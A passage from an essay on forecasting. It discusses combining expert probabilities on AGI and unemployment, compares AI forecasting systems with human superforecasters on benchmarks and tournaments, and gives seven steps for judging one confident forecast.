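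Splitting the question also shows where the difference comes from. If the analyst accepts the specialist's 90% for AGI but keeps the economists' 30% for unemployment, she gets 27%. If she keeps the 50% for AGI but accepts his 90% for unemployment, she gets 46.5%. His opinion about the labour market, where his training helps least, therefore affects the result more than his opinion about AGI. Even if arguments about chips and algorithms persuaded him to accept 50% for AGI, his estimate would still be 46.5%, almost three times what she gets by combining 50% for AGI with the economists' 30%.

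The calculation works only if both groups have the same event in mind. If the specialists mean AI that can do every job and the economists imagine a better chatbot, the 30% doesn't apply to the event the specialists are forecasting. Timing also matters, because AGI that arrives in December 2035 will have had little time to affect employment in 2036. The analyst could ask the economists about early and late arrival separately.

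The economists' two numbers also don't show how much unemployment AGI would cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* uses an election to explain the problem. A bad economy may help the opposition win and then persist after the election, so the economy could be worse when the opposition wins even if its victory does no harm. Similarly, a deep recession could raise unemployment and also delay AGI by cutting investment, which would increase the chance of high unemployment in a world without AGI. The analyst can still use the numbers to estimate how likely high unemployment is, but a government that wants to know whether delaying AGI would protect jobs would have to ask a different question.

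### AI systems as generalist forecasters

AI systems can now answer the same questions as superforecasters in minutes. Like superforecasters, they forecast across many fields without specializing in any, but they can read far more. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published in Telling the Future by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes how Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

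On short-term questions, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. Metaculus compares a team of ten bots with its ten professional forecasters on a scale where zero is a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last two results are too close to zero to show that either side was better, but four of the ten professionals each beat every bot in the summer. AI systems came first, second and fifth in another Metaculus tournament, which was open to anyone and ended in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

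The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes a similar claim, but the comparison is weaker because the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and the AI systems answered later questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they usually do better in teams. Good Judgment has a reason to object because it sells superforecasters' services. The institute plans to collect new human forecasts, which should partly resolve the dispute.

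Five months before the institute's claim, its expert panel had forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters on this benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives median answers of 2028 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts. Both dates already look late, although matching the superforecasters isn't the same as beating them. Many of the panelists also said a win wouldn't mean much, because the benchmark has many questions about weather, sport and finance, for which a machine can look up plenty of data.

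It is unclear how much judgement these systems add to the market prices they see. Dominus found that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entries did worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none was demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests. That includes the superforecasters, who also saw the prices. When the institute ran ordinary models without showing them the price, they scored 51.5 on a scale where always answering 50% earns 50. With the price, they scored 68.1, but they would have scored about 71 by repeating it. Market prices for a question about AGI in 2045 are much less trustworthy, so they give a system that relies on them little useful information.

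A system that is less accurate than the market can still improve a combined forecast. Bridgewater's system was slightly less accurate than the market on 1,610 questions, but combining its forecasts with the market price gave better results than the price alone, so it must have made partly different mistakes. Alur and colleagues also found that asking a language model to read all the forecasts and choose a final number did worse than a simple average, because the model gave too much weight to unusual opinions. They got better results with a system that looks for facts on which the forecasts disagree and searches for the answers. People who lead a panel of human experts could do the same before averaging the experts' forecasts.

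AI progress is one of the subjects AI forecasters have predicted worst. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year. One failure it lists is the 5% chance they gave in early summer to AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. This may be partly because good forecasters usually assume the world will change slowly. Metaculus, for example, instructs its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo. That is good advice for most elections and treaties, but not for a field where a test can go from almost impossible to easy within a year.

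Telling a system to assume that AGI is near doesn't fix this. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that the system then raises its estimates for all questions about AI without working out what would follow. In the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI systems were much worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The analyst in the unemployment example needs conditional answers, so an AI system would be a doubtful replacement for her economists.

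Nobody has yet been able to score AI forecasters on predictions that reach decades ahead. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* compared estimates of the chance that the rate of colds in the United States will halve by 2040. Two AI systems gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their close agreement doesn't show that they were right, because all three may have relied on the same studies and the same base rate.

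The two systems also put the chance of a treaty in which the US and China would slow down AI and verify each other's compliance at 1% and 2.2%. Scott Alexander, who wrote the article and belongs to a movement working for such a treaty, didn't accept these forecasts. He thought the question was unlike those on which the systems had proved themselves, but admitted that it looked bad to reject their advice the first time it seriously challenged his views. His reason is good, but he would have been more convincing if he had decided which questions to trust them on before he saw their answers. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) may help readers decide which political questions to trust AI forecasts on, since it publishes expert, crowd and AI forecasts of the same events before anyone knows the outcomes.

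For now, an AI system is most useful as one more generalist in the pool. On questions that resolve within about a year, it should get about as much weight as a good superforecaster. Several systems that use the same models and news should split that weight.

### How to judge one confident forecast

Suppose a well-known AI researcher says she is 95% sure that AI will halve the number of working lawyers by 2032. A reader can check such a forecast in seven steps.

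1. Before reading her reasons, write down your own probability. Also write down exactly what would have to happen for her to be right, such as which country she means and whether part-time lawyers count.
2. List the steps that the forecast depends on, and mark the ones she has studied. She probably knows whether AI will be able to draft a contract, but not whether courts will let it represent a client, or whether cheaper legal advice will lead people to ask for more of it.
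3. Look up her earlier forecasts on the same kinds of question. Ignore the ones that almost anyone would have got right, and count several predictions from one theory as roughly one.
4. Ask how likely her main argument is to be wrong, and what she would believe if it were. If there is a one in five chance that it fails, and she would then say 20%, she can't reasonably be more than 84% sure.
5. For each step outside her field, find people who have studied it and ask for their probability, assuming that the earlier steps have happened. They should answer before they hear hers.
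6. Average the answers for each step, using the median if you can't tell who has taken the question seriously. Don't make the result more extreme unless the people had different evidence. Then combine the steps, and include the chance that the number of lawyers halves for some other reason.
7. If your result is far from 95%, replace your numbers with hers one step at a time to find out which one makes the most difference, and spend any further reading on that step. If it turns out to be the behaviour of courts, another paper on language models won't help much.
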